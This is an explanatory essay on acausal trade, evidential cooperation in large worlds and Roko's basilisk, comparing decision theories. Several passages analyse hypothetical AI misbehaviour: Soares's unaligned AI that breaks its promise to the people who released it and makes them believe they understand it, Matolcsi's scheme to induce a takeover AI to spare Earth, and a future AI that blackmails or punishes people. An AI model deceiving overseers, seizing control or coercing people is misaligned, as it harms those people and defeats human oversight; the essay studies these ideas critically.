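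Distance makes this harder than it is for twins in neighbouring rooms. In a 2019 post, also called *Acausal Trade*, Armstrong distinguishes a copy in the next room, whom the agent will interact with after both have decided, from a copy in the next universe, whom it will never meet. He found that his simple method for preventing acausal trade works only when the copy is in the next universe.

A second objection is that there are too many possible partners. One agent might want more paperclips and another more gold obelisks, and A can't serve them all. LessWrong suggests that A should spread its favours among possible partners in proportion to how likely each is to exist. But if A thinks that exactly one of a hundred equally likely partners exists, each has an *e* of 0.01. A favour that only one of them wants would then have to be worth more than a hundred times what A gives up to do it, even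 with perfect dependence.

Armstrong found that trade falls faster than one might expect when fewer agents take part in a trading network, an effect he calls a "double decrease". Each participant gets less out of a smaller network and so contributes less to it. Doubts about whether partners exist therefore reduce both the expected number of participants and the amount each one contributes.

LessWrong's account of acausal trade also includes trade with agents that might have existed but don't, even those in what it calls "impossible possible worlds". Armstrong leaves these agents out of his model. He warns that if an agent owed something to everyone it might have been, acausal trade could turn into everyone maximising a single combined set of values, which would no longer look much like trade.

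Two agents that had found each other would still have to agree on terms without negotiating. In the 10-for-30 trade, each gains a net 20 units. Suppose A would rather give only 5 units, creating 15 for B, while B still gives 10 to create 30 for A. A then nets 25 units and B nets 5. B is still better off than with no trade, so A might insist on these terms, hoping that B foresees this and accepts. But B might equally insist on the even split, and if both hold out, neither gives anything.

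The terms of the trade also affect how much dependence each side needs. On the lopsided terms, A needs its giving to raise the chance that B gives by only one sixth, but B needs its giving to raise the chance that A gives by two thirds. Armstrong defines a fair deal as one from which both sides gain the same amount, and he explicitly sets aside the problems of bargaining and of comparing one agent's units with another's. If we measured B's gains in units half as large, a different deal would look equal.

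### Why would a powerful agent pay a weak one?

LessWrong concedes that the weaker side must have something worthwhile to offer. Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, thinks weakness causes a worse problem. In an essay on whether advanced AI systems would trade with humans, he imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and people who decide whether to release it. They want to release it only if it will later give them half of the universe it can reach.

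The people can't fully understand the AI's code. They judge that it looks trustworthy, estimate a 50 percent chance that it will pay, and release it. Soares argues that the AI has no reason to pay, because they would also have released an AI that looked the same but meant to cheat. In the terms used above, their *p* and *q* are equal. An FDT agent doesn't cooperate with someone who would act the same way regardless, so even a very clever AI that follows FDT faithfully does best by keeping everything.

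Soares accepts that the AI has an incentive to make itself easy to understand, but thinks it has a stronger one to make people believe that they understand it when they don't. He adds that people who could read an AI's intentions well enough to bargain with it could probably build one that treated them well without any bargain.

His argument is convincing within its scope because it follows from the condition that makes acausal trade possible. But it also works against the partner, since a weak agent that can't tell whether its partner will give should not give either. Two agents that both follow FDT can easily end up with nothing.

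### Critch's shared norms

Critch accepts that civilisations with no causal contact might have something to offer each other, but he thinks writers on the subject have focused on the wrong kind of deal. In the standard story, humanity simulates an alien civilisation, which simulates humanity in turn, and they agree that humans will make some beautiful paperclips while the aliens look after some animals. Critch objects that arguments and proofs about each other would take far less computation than nested simulations. He also thinks bargaining with one civilisation at a time is inefficient, and that a civilisation would do better to work out what a great many others value and produce that, so that all of them have a reason to reward it.

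He then suggests that, besides trading, civilisations could converge on norms, including norms about which trades to refuse, and that each would have some influence over what the others come to accept. He calls the result "acausal normalcy". His main candidate for such a norm is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders, which means crossing them only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. The norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our surroundings with copies of themselves.

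Critch uses Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem with a six-line proof, to address the worry that norms are circular if they refer to other people's reasoning about norms. Suppose that a group will cooperate if it can prove that "if our cooperation is provable, we will cooperate". The lemma shows that the group does cooperate. He thinks moral philosophers have long been doing something roughly similar when they ask which principles everyone would still accept after reflecting on them.

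This improves on searching for a single partner, because an agent that follows a widely shared norm doesn't have to know which of a hundred possible partners exists. A simple norm also gives it obvious terms to settle on without bargaining. Keeping out of others' territory may require little sacrifice, and when the sacrifice is small compared with the benefit, a much weaker dependence between the agents' decisions is enough.

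Still, Critch offers respect for boundaries as a plausible guess, and he says that a full account of the shared norms is beyond him. A reader of his essay points out that the more powerful a civilisation is, the less it needs anyone's cooperation. And even if every civilisation respected boundaries, each might do so out of self-interest rather than because the others do. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically, and he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

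### Could distant civilisations pay for human survival?

Soares's essay prompted a more specific proposal. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) considers what humanity could do for people in other possible worlds if it succeeded in building AI that shares its values. Matolcsi traces the general idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted to a mailing list in 2007.

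In Matolcsi's plan, our successful descendants use a small part of their resources to run many realistic simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI. If an AI takes over a simulated world and promptly alters its own code so that it and its successors will leave the people on Earth alive and free, the descendants reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. If it harms the people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.

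Now suppose that an AI takes over a world like ours and can't tell whether it is in one of the simulations. If it spares Earth and the world is real, it loses one planet but can still take the rest of the universe. If it spares Earth and the world is simulated, it gains ten planets. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is more than 1 in 11.

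Matolcsi regards this as acausal trade between worlds where humanity succeeds and worlds where it fails, but finds it easier to think about as a simulation. He admits that for each Earth saved in a world where humanity fails, people have to give up several planets in one where it succeeds. Someone who cares only about the total amount of good in all these worlds might refuse the bargain.

Soares had raised three objections to a similar proposal. One is that too few worlds may succeed to provide the resources for the trade. Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance is expressing their own uncertainty, which doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in 20 percent of possible futures. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, it happens in about one future in 38 billion trillion, and the survivors would have barely enough resources to get a single star back in trade. Matolcsi doubts that the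 outcome is nearly that settled. He also sees no reason to count only futures that branch off from today, since the survivors could come from worlds that diverged from ours 200 years ago.

Soares also objects that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to trade with. Some failed worlds would contain AIs that want paperclips, others would contain AIs that want gold obelisks, and there are vastly many other possible goals. Matolcsi replies that the survivors don't have to guess. They give the simulated AI planets to use however it likes, and the AI in the real world spares Earth because it can't tell whether it is real or simulated.

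In a long exchange in the comments, Soares maintained that the survivors would be sampling from a far wider range of AIs than the laws of physics actually produce. Any particular real AI would then hardly ever be simulated, so it could be almost certain that it was real. Matolcsi answered that a young AI knows no better than the survivors which AIs physics tends to produce. If humanity succeeds in half of all worlds and runs two simulations in each of those, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated. Any odd detail it notices about its world is equally surprising whether the world is real or simulated. Neither persuaded the other, and they discussed betting $100 on the verdict of a panel of judges.

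Matolcsi's argument seems stronger than Soares's as long as the AI can't estimate how often minds like its own arise. His plan makes this more likely by requiring the AI to commit before it becomes much more intelligent. But Soares also objected that an AI that cares about the outside world wouldn't decide by counting its copies, and Matolcsi's two-thirds figure is not a reply to that objection.

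Soares's remaining objection is that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi says he would contribute from his own share, and that only a few people need to agree with him.

Only the survivors need something like FDT to take part in this bargain. If the AI is in a simulation, sparing Earth causes the simulators to reward it, so a CDT agent with the same doubts about where it is could accept the offer. But the survivors have already succeeded by the time they can reward a simulated AI, and doing so won't cause an AI in another world to spare anyone. They have to reason that AIs elsewhere are responding to a forecast of whether people like them would give the reward.

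Soares thinks anyone looking for hope in trade should consider a simpler possibility, an ordinary sale with both parties present. An AI that destroyed humanity might keep scans of human brains and later sell them to kindly aliens it met at the edge of its territory.

### What the agents have to believe

To make an ordinary acausal trade, A has to believe that B probably exists, that B wants something A can supply, and that B can predict A well enough to give only if A does. These factual claims about another mind may be very hard to support, but A could believe them without holding any unusual view of time, causation or mathematics.

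B must also care about what happens in places it will never see. An agent that wants only pleasant experiences for itself gains nothing from the trade, because A's actions can never affect it. People have such remote concerns all the time, according to a reply on LessWrong to the objection that nobody could. They grieve over the suffering of people who died centuries ago, and over the destruction of an ancient artefact that other news reports say never existed.

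One of the beliefs is causal. A has to believe that giving up its 10 units will produce 30 units of what B wants. This production happens entirely in A's own region, and A doesn't have to believe that its gift causes B's. Drescher draws the same distinction in his talk, using a hand-raising case much like Ahmed's. He thinks one can act for the sake of a fact about the distant past without changing or causing it.

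A needs to believe that B would probably have kept its resources if A's reasoning had ended in "keep". An FDT agent accepts the same kind of conditional about its predictor in Newcomb's problem, and the conditional about B is just as hard to evaluate when B runs different code. A CDT agent can agree with A about B's existence, values and skill as a predictor, and can even be sure that B's choice will match its own. It will still keep its 10 units, because it doesn't count B's gift as a consequence of its own gift.

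## Cooperation with unknown agents in a very large universe

In the trade of 10 units for 30, A had to raise the chance that B gave by more than a third. An agent with a vast number of possible partners might need only a much weaker link to each. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argued that people should therefore give weight to the values of distant agents who reason as they do, because this makes it more likely that those agents will do the same. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality, but the usual name is now evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Unlike acausal trade, ECL doesn't require anyone to model a particular partner.

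### Superrationality

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from one of Hofstadter's. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, or defect and get $5. Each player cares only about their own money. The letter says the organiser picked people who think alike about such problems.

If everyone cooperates, each player gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. But defecting always pays a player $5 more, whatever the others do, so a CDT agent defects. An agent that takes the similarity into account needs to know *d*, the amount by which its cooperation raises the probability that each of the others cooperates. Cooperating is better if

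19 × $2 × d > $5

which means that *d* must be above about 13 percent.

Hofstadter denied that this reasoning relies on "telepathy or bizarre forms of causality". He compared the players to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. Every child who divides correctly gets 39, and no child's answer affects another's.

A player called Dennis can't do better by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to favour him, and the same selfish reasoning would lead a player called Dana to make an exception for herself.

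Too much information about the other players can also stop a player's choice from being useful evidence about theirs. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker, with an excellent record of predicting replies, who tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now provides almost no further evidence about the others, so an EDT agent defects. Everyone else has heard similar news and does the same. People on Earth usually have plenty of other evidence about each other, so Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little in their dealings. But nobody has such evidence about civilisations too far away to observe.

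### Evidence for a large universe

*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) describes three ways in which the universe could contain many such civilisations. The simplest is that space continues far beyond what we can see. The measured curvature of space is very close to zero. In the standard cosmological model, space is infinite if its curvature is zero or negative, and finite but still large if its curvature is slightly positive. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011) estimated a 99 percent probability that the whole universe is at least 251 times as large as the part we can observe.

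A second possibility is eternal inflation, a popular account of the early universe in which ours is one of many "bubble" universes. The third is Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world keeps splitting into branches that can't affect each other. Physicists disagree about Everett's interpretation, which 18 percent of experts in a 2011 poll named as their favourite.

Only one of the three has to be true, but a large universe could still contain almost no intelligent life. Estimates of how often such life arises vary enormously, and a universe 251 times the size of the visible one might contain nobody else. These are questions for physics and biology, and a CDT agent can give the same answers as anyone else.

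### A million civilisations

Suppose that cooperating costs us 1 unit, and that a million other civilisations face a similar choice. Each is 0.1 percentage points likelier to cooperate given that we do, and each cooperation is worth 0.01 units to us. We can then expect 1,000 more of them to cooperate, for a gain of

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 units

Cooperating leaves us 9 units better off, but the result depends heavily on the link:

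| Change in each civilisation's chance of cooperating | Expected gain | After the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 percentage points | 10 | 9 |
| +0.01 percentage points | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | −1 |
| −0.1 percentage points | −10 | −11 |

If we don't know which row we are in, we have to average over them. If the only candidates are +0.1 and zero, we should cooperate if we give +0.1 a probability of more than 10 percent. If they are +0.1 and −0.1, that probability must be more than 55 percent.

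If the links are independent, the gain of 10 units does not depend on an unlikely event. Oesterheld compares the situation to a box of a million balls, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains plenty of blue balls. But suppose instead that there is a one in a thousand chance that every civilisation copies our choice, and that otherwise none does. The expected gain is still 10 units, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that we make a sacrifice and get nothing in return.

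The last row of the table could describe us only if we were a very unusual civilisation, because there is a limit to how much negative correlation a group can contain. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing. Oesterheld gives a formula for this limit. It implies that if all the civilisations are linked to each other in the same way, one civilisation's cooperation can reduce the expected number of other cooperators by at most one. We would then lose 0.01 units, not 10.

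### More givers, but also more recipients

The example assumes that each cooperation is worth 0.01 units to us no matter how many civilisations there are. Oesterheld imagines a billion agents each becoming 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, which adds 10 million cooperators. If each of these divided its gift equally among a billion sets of values, ours would receive a hundredth of one gift in total.

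Numbers do help if many agents share our values, because a gift to those values then counts for all of them. But those agents will tend to copy us if we defect, too, and their defecting is good for our values. Chi and Aldred include this in a model with a million agents, of whom 10,000 (including us) share our values. Each agent can either produce $1 worth of what it values or produce $3 worth of benefits and spread them evenly over everyone. Our own values receive 1 percent of each $3, or 3 cents. Whatever we choose, agents who share our values become 0.2 percentage points likelier to choose it, and the rest become 0.1 percentage points likelier. The expected benefits to our values are:

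| Source | If we defect | If we cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Our own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Agents who share our values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Cooperating does better here, and it would still do better, by about $15 to $11, if both links were half as strong. It does worse if the link to agents with other values falls below about 0.07 percentage points while the link to agents who share our values stays at 0.2. In a large enough population, the result depends on the ratio between the two links, so a bigger universe can make up for weak links but not for being linked mainly to agents who already share our values.

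### What to do for whom

The agents we help by cooperating may be different from the agents who help us. Chi and Aldred imagine three agents that reason alike. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. B can't give A anything, but C can. Since C reasons like A, A has reason to give if doing so makes it likely enough that C will give too.

Oesterheld concludes that everyone who reasons this way should maximise the same weighted sum of all their values, without favouring their own. If each agent refused to give up 100 units to produce 101 for someone else, all of them would miss a small gain. In practice, he recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our better-informed descendants, including any superintelligent AI, reason well about such questions. Finnveden adds in *Implications of ECL*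 that people who mainly want to create good futures and people who mainly want to prevent terrible ones should care more about each other's values.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Johannes Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem. In one example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice's benefit equals the total spent on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns on each agent's spending, so *x* units from either agent add √(2x) to his benefit. If both spend everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, she gets 11 and he gets 4.

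Many other divisions would leave both better off. Treutlein suggests that agents who can't communicate might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two gains. It gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. He prefers this to rescaling everyone's values and adding them up, which can leave some agents worse off than if they hadn't cooperated.

He then makes the agents uncertain about what others value. Suppose that everyone adopts the compromise, that there are two types of agent, and that each type can give up 10 units to create 30 for the other. Let *p* be the probability that a given distant agent is of the other type. In a large population, the compromise benefits an agent if

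30 × p > 10 × (1 − p)

so *p* has to be above one quarter. The right-hand side is there because agents of its own type will also be giving up resources it would have liked them to keep. How fast the gains shrink as *p* falls depends on the returns to spending. With square-root returns they fall roughly with the square of *p*, which is the "double decrease" that Armstrong found, but with logarithmic returns they fall more slowly.

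Treutlein represents the link between choices with Spohn's dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's act is best given what that act indicates about everyone else. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma qualifies, as does any other outcome that leaves everyone better off than if each had pursued only its own goals. The ​concept therefore doesn't determine the terms of a compromise.

Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, though he thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. Whether infinitely many agents gain $1 each or $2 each, the total is infinite, so we can't compare the outcomes by adding up the gains. He also leaves aside how anyone could discover whether two agents' decisions are linked. His model shows what linked agents could gain, but it provides no evidence that humans are linked to anyone.

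### Does the argument need FDT?

A CDT agent has no reason to cooperate with unknown agents just because the universe is large. Treating its choice as linked to theirs requires another decision theory, and EDT provides the most direct way to do so. Treutlein assumes EDT throughout, while Oesterheld tries to stay neutral among the theories that support superrationality.

EDT can also include evidence that FDT excludes, such as the inherited temperament that linked the two agents from one lineage. Similarly, a civilisation that finds itself cooperating has some evidence that evolution favours generosity, and therefore that distant species are generous too.

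An EDT agent might disregard it as well. If the agent already knows it has generous impulses, acting on them tells it nothing new about evolution. Oesterheld makes a similar point about medical cases with the example of a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain once you know the sprinkler was on. He thinks ECL should rest instead on the correlation between agents with similar decision procedures, where FDT would presumably agree with EDT.

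*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* disputes even that. It argues that real agents can't carry out FDT perfectly, so each will use some approximation, and no two approximations are likely to be exactly the same. Because both approximations derive from the ideal theory, each agent's choice is evidence about the other's. But neither approximation depends on the other, so if an agent supposes counterfactually that its own returns "cooperate", the other's output stays the same. An FDT agent that reasons this way defects, whereas an agent using an evidential version of the theory can cooperate.

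A defender could reply that the two agents share a function because both are answering the same abstract question, whether agents like them should cooperate. That is plausible, but it requires the same kind of judgement as deciding whether a predictor's code depends on the agent's, and FDT still has no method for making that judgement.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes an FDT agent as considering only what agents with exactly its own observations should do. This is a separate difficulty, because a distant civilisation will have made different observations. An agent could avoid this problem by choosing a policy for every position it might have occupied, but that doesn't help if the approximations differ.

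FDT is therefore not necessary for ECL and may not be sufficient. If the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, even a CDT agent has a causal reason to commit now to cooperating across branches that have yet to split, because its present self will cause all its future selves in those branches. Oesterheld notes that this gives it no reason to cooperate with civilisations that are already separate.

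Treutlein also mentions a wager. Someone who thinks EDT is probably wrong might still follow its advice here, because so much more is at stake if it is right. People who are confident in CDT may reasonably distrust this wager, as they would other bets on a small chance of an enormous payoff.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that our decisions are linked only to those of near-copies of ourselves, who mostly share our values, so cooperating with them would gain us little. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory. This shows that links to such agents are possible, but not that they are strong compared with links to agents who share our values. *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, the LessWrong version of Chi and Aldred's essay, calls the relative strength of these two kinds of link "highly contested". Chi thinks it is favourable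 enough to make ECL worthwhile, but the essay takes no position.

The objection seems strongest when applied to people who have never thought about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Oesterheld accepts that an agent who cooperates for superrational reasons learns nothing about agents who reject such reasoning. But he argues that even if the decisions of 99.99 percent of agents weren't linked to ours at all, the remaining agents could still be very numerous.

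We also know almost nothing about what distant agents value, and they know as little about us. Chi and Aldred reply that some broad guesses are safe, for example that agents who think about ECL usually prefer more resources to fewer. They also suggest that agents could commit now to benefiting others and leave the details to successors who know more. This makes the first step similar for everyone, but the benefits still depend on somebody eventually working out what the others want.

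Uncertainty about the sign of the effect is harder to answer. Even if our cooperation makes other agents more cooperative, some of them may help agents whose goals we find appalling. Refusing to cooperate wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because agents that gain from the arrangement have no reason to copy our refusal. Our choices might also be linked to distant events we can't imagine. Defenders of ECL point out that if such links exist, everything else we do has unknown distant effects too, whether or not we think about them. This is a fair reply to someone who singles out ECL, but it gives no reason to expect the total effect to be positive. With equal chances of +0.1 and −0.1 in the million-civilisation example, the expected gain is zero and we still lose 1 unit by cooperating.

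A LessWrong reader suspects that many sceptics simply don't care much about events they can never affect. A co-author of the essay agrees that ECL would have little practical importance for such people.

For those who do care, Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* tentatively estimates that cooperation with distant evolved aliens should make us care 1.5 to 10 times more about benefiting distant civilisations than we otherwise would. Even a tenfold increase might not change the plans of someone who started out caring very little.

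### Bostrom's cosmic host

In the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) suggests that there may already be norms based on the preferences or agreements of what he calls a "cosmic host". He thinks we may have moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligent AI that respects those norms. He writes that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth might be like a person selfishly pursuing only their own interests. He compares insisting that our own norms must prevail to arrogance.

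Bostrom's advice resembles Oesterheld's, but it could be sound even if our choices weren't linked to anyone else's. A powerful host might reward or punish newcomers it encountered, and a CDT agent would take that into account. But the proposal requires a belief about who exists and what they want. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critical reply on LessWrong, argues that Bostrom's assumptions about how advanced AI systems and aliens would think, and whether they would want to expand, need better support.

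## Roko's basilisk: the argument and the objections to it

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko wrote about an AI that would one day punish people for having done too little to bring it about. Unlike Bostrom's cosmic host, which may already exist and could punish newcomers when it meets them, this AI did not exist yet and might never exist. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because anyone who understood it was supposedly in danger.

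Roko's post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The day before, he had written about people who want to give everything they can to protect humanity's future without neglecting their families. He was then an intern at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's research organisation. Some of its donors had partners who threatened to leave them over giving away too much of the couple's money.

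### What Roko wrote

Roko imagined a superintelligent AI that takes control of the world and carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Such an AI would do so much good that everyone would gain if it became more likely. Roko suggested that it might therefore have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future) but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing those risks. Donors who foresaw the punishment would give more.

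The AI would gain nothing by punishing people who ignored the whole subject, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know it exists. By the same logic, Roko thought a donor who had worked through the argument was in more danger than one who hadn't. He imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for people who ignored the subject and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who were trying to help. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

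Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. In the comments he asked for a replacement that "can't use negative incentives" on people trying to reduce the risks. When another commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates instead of more donations, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

He also offered donors a way out, which gave the post its title. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, someone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of the world. Roko thought a donor who firmly intended to give away the winnings would therefore meet the AI's demand by spending only the price of a ticket. The AI has little reason to accept this, because lotteries pay out less than they take in, so across all the branches the cause receives less than if the donor had given it the ticket money directly.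 The threat itself doesn't depend on the many-worlds interpretation.

Later retellings changed most of these details. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* leaves out the donors and the AI's good intentions, and describes an all-powerful AI that might punish us for eternity if we don't help to create it. In the 2020 blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, the AI is still benevolent, but it tortures clones of people who didn't give all their money to Yudkowsky's institute. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* presents the argument as a reason to support such projects, but Roko meant it as a reason to change one.

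According to the same article, the idea did not begin with Roko. In March 2010, years before his series on acausal trade, Armstrong wrote about "acausal blackmail" after Yudkowsky described it at a workshop. By July, people at the institute were discussing something like the basilisk.

### The premises

Roko didn't set out his argument in numbered steps, but it needs at least the first five of these premises. Many retellings add the sixth.

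| | Premise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People will build an AI that controls the world and pursues humanity's extrapolated values. | Forecasting |
| 2 | Donations make this more likely, or make it happen sooner. | Forecasting |
| 3 | The AI will make a few people suffer if that does enough good for everyone else. | Ethics |
| 4 | The AI will punish people because it is useful to be an agent that does, even though the behaviour it wanted to influence is over. | Decision theory |
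| 5 | Donors can tell that the AI will do this, and will give more as a result. | Forecasting |
| 6 | A copy's suffering is one's own. | Personal identity |

Follow-through, which means carrying out a threat or promise after it can no longer influence anyone, is the only part of the argument that requires an unusual decision theory. An AI that followed CDT would not punish the donors, even if it believed everything else in the table.

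### Does the argument need copies?

According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko's post suggested that the AI might simulate donors to predict what they would do, then punish the simulations to influence the originals. But Roko doesn't mention copies when he states the threat, and the threat doesn't need them. He was writing about people who were donors in 2010, many of whom could hope to live long enough to meet the AI, so it could punish them in person. According to a comment under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, retellings bring in clones because they assume the victim has died by then.

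The only simulation in LessWrong's explanation of the argument is a person simulating the AI in their head, which someone who has thought hard about the AI has a better chance of doing. The explanation does not involve copies of the donors.

RationalWiki's article nevertheless claims that the threat means nothing to anyone who doesn't regard a copy's suffering as their own. This can't be true of donors who are still alive when the AI punishes them. It isn't quite true of dead ones either, because a threat only requires its target to care about the victim. Parents pay ransoms without believing that they are their children. One reader of *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, who cares less about clones than about almost anyone else, remarks that the AI would do better to threaten friends and family. A donor who suspected they were already the simulation would have a selfish reason to give. One defence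 of taking the box with the bomb uses the same idea, but RationalWiki's article says that Roko didn't.

Copies also make the AI's motive harder to understand. It wants to be built sooner because people die every day that it doesn't exist. Another reader of the blog post points out that if it can reconstruct dead donors well enough to punish them, it can presumably also reconstruct everyone else who died too soon and give them a good life. Its arrival date would then matter much less, and it would have less reason to threaten anyone. If it can't reconstruct the dead, it can't punish them. The second possibility seems more likely, since most of the information needed to rebuild someone who died decades earlier would be gone.

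### Alice and Bob

In LessWrong's simpler two-agent version, Alice lives before Bob. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has an exact copy of Bob's source code and is certain that somebody will run it one day. She can therefore work out what Bob will do if she leaves him nothing, so his threat influences her before he exists.

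Suppose Alice's help is worth 100 units to Bob and that punishing her would cost him 10. We can leave out the rewards. When Bob finally makes his choice, Alice has already made hers:

| | Alice helped | Alice refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes refusal | 100 | −10 |
| Bob never punishes | 100 | 0 |

If Alice helped, Bob has nothing to punish. If she refused, he loses 10 units by punishing her and still doesn't get the help. A CDT agent in Bob's place therefore never punishes. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. In a 2014 explanation reproduced on LessWrong, Yudkowsky calls this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, but not a decisive one. People who think that rational agents can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma usually reject CDT, and the theories that allow this cooperation might also allow Bob to punish Alice.

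LessWrong compares Alice and Bob to two copies of one program in a prisoner's dilemma, because Alice has, in effect, a copy of Bob in her head. Parfit's hitchhiker is a closer comparison. The driver rescues the hitchhiker only if she can tell that he will pay her later, when paying no longer helps him. Alice's decision to help Bob likewise depends on whether she can tell that he would punish her for refusing, even once punishment no longer helps him. Unlike the hitchhiker, who has to keep his promise after it has worked, Bob has to carry out his threat only if it fails.

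Whether the AI influences the donors depends on what its decision procedure would do when it eventually runs, and on whether they can work this out in advance. A commitment that nobody could have foreseen would influence nobody, whenever the AI made it. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* describes the AI as making its commitment after the donors have already decided, which makes sense only by "the magic of Timeless Decision Theory". Roko's word "precommitted" invites this reading.

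### When would punishment pay?

An FDT agent in Bob's place would compare policies. Let *p* be the probability that Alice helps in the hypothetical where Bob's policy is to punish refusal, and let *q* be the probability that she helps in the one where he never punishes. Let V be the value of her help and C the cost of punishing her. Bob has to punish only if she refuses, so the policy of punishing is better when

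V × (p − q) > C × (1 − p)

The left side is the value of the help multiplied by how much the policy raises its probability. The right side is the expected loss from following through.

Suppose Alice predicts Bob fairly well. She helps 60 percent of the time if he is a punisher and 10 percent of the time if he isn't. The policy then gains him 100 × 0.5 = 50 units and loses him 10 × 0.4 = 4, which leaves him 46 units better off.

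Now suppose that Alice can't tell a Bob who would punish her from a Bob who wouldn't. She is nervous and helps 60 percent of the time in either case. Both *p* and *q* are 0.6, so the left side is zero, and Bob would lose 4 units on average by punishing and gain nothing. Alice is just as frightened as before, but her fear no longer gives Bob a reason to punish her, because it doesn't depend on what he would really do.

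Soares applied the same condition to people who couldn't tell whether an AI would pay them back for releasing it.

### What could a donor know?

Roko's donors were in a much worse position than Alice. Nobody had written the AI's code, and nobody knew who would write it, or when, or on what principles. In his first comment on the post, Yudkowsky wrote that thinking about such an AI in "sufficient detail" was the only thing that could give it a motive to follow through, and that he wasn't sure he knew enough to do so himself. By 2014 he was saying more bluntly that, as far as he could tell, nobody on Earth knew enough to get blackmailed this way even if they tried.

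Roko's post is vague about whom the AI would punish. In one sentence it punishes everyone who knew about the risks and gave less than all their disposable income. A little later it punishes perhaps the less generous half of the people who are trying to help. Someone who gives away 80 percent of their disposable income would be punished under the first rule but probably not under the second. If Roko couldn't say whom the AI would punish, his readers could hardly have adjusted their donations to what it would really do.

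A donor who doesn't have the AI's code would be arguing in a circle to conclude that any superintelligent AI with this goal would see an advantage in punishing people. There is an advantage only if donors' expectations depend on what the AI would do, and that dependence is what the donor was trying to establish. Circular expectations can sometimes support themselves, as they do when two FairBots cooperate, but the FairBots can do this only because each has the other's code.

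Yudkowsky also objects that the AI would much rather be feared than have to punish anyone. In the example with the nervous Alice, a Bob who only seems to be a punisher gets her help 60 percent of the time and saves the 4 units. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has the same temptation to persuade the other player to cooperate and then defect. Alice can rule out that Bob is pretending only if she knows him extremely well.

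An AI that does not exist yet can't try to look ruthless. Any fear people felt in July 2010 came from Roko's post or from earlier talk at the institute, and they would have read and heard the same things even if the eventual AI were going to forgive everybody. By the time the AI exists and can look up how much each person gave, the donations will already have happened, for reasons unrelated to its policy. At that point, an FDT agent has no more reason than a CDT agent to torture people.

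Yudkowsky thinks two AI systems that badly wanted to cooperate might overcome this problem by learning a great deal about each other, since both would benefit. But a donor has no incentive to study a blackmailer closely enough for the blackmail to work.

Each of these objections amounts to the claim that *p* and *q* in the formula are equal or nearly equal. They are convincing against Roko's version, and they don't depend on how kind the AI is or how few resources it would need to punish people.

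### Would a benevolent AI torture its supporters?

The most natural reaction to Roko's post is that an AI which tortures people for giving too little is not benevolent. Yudkowsky reacted this way too, holding that torture and blackmail are themselves contrary to ordinary human values. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as putting the probability that a friendly AI would torture people this way at "~0". He said that if he had expected some design to behave like that, he would have built a different one.

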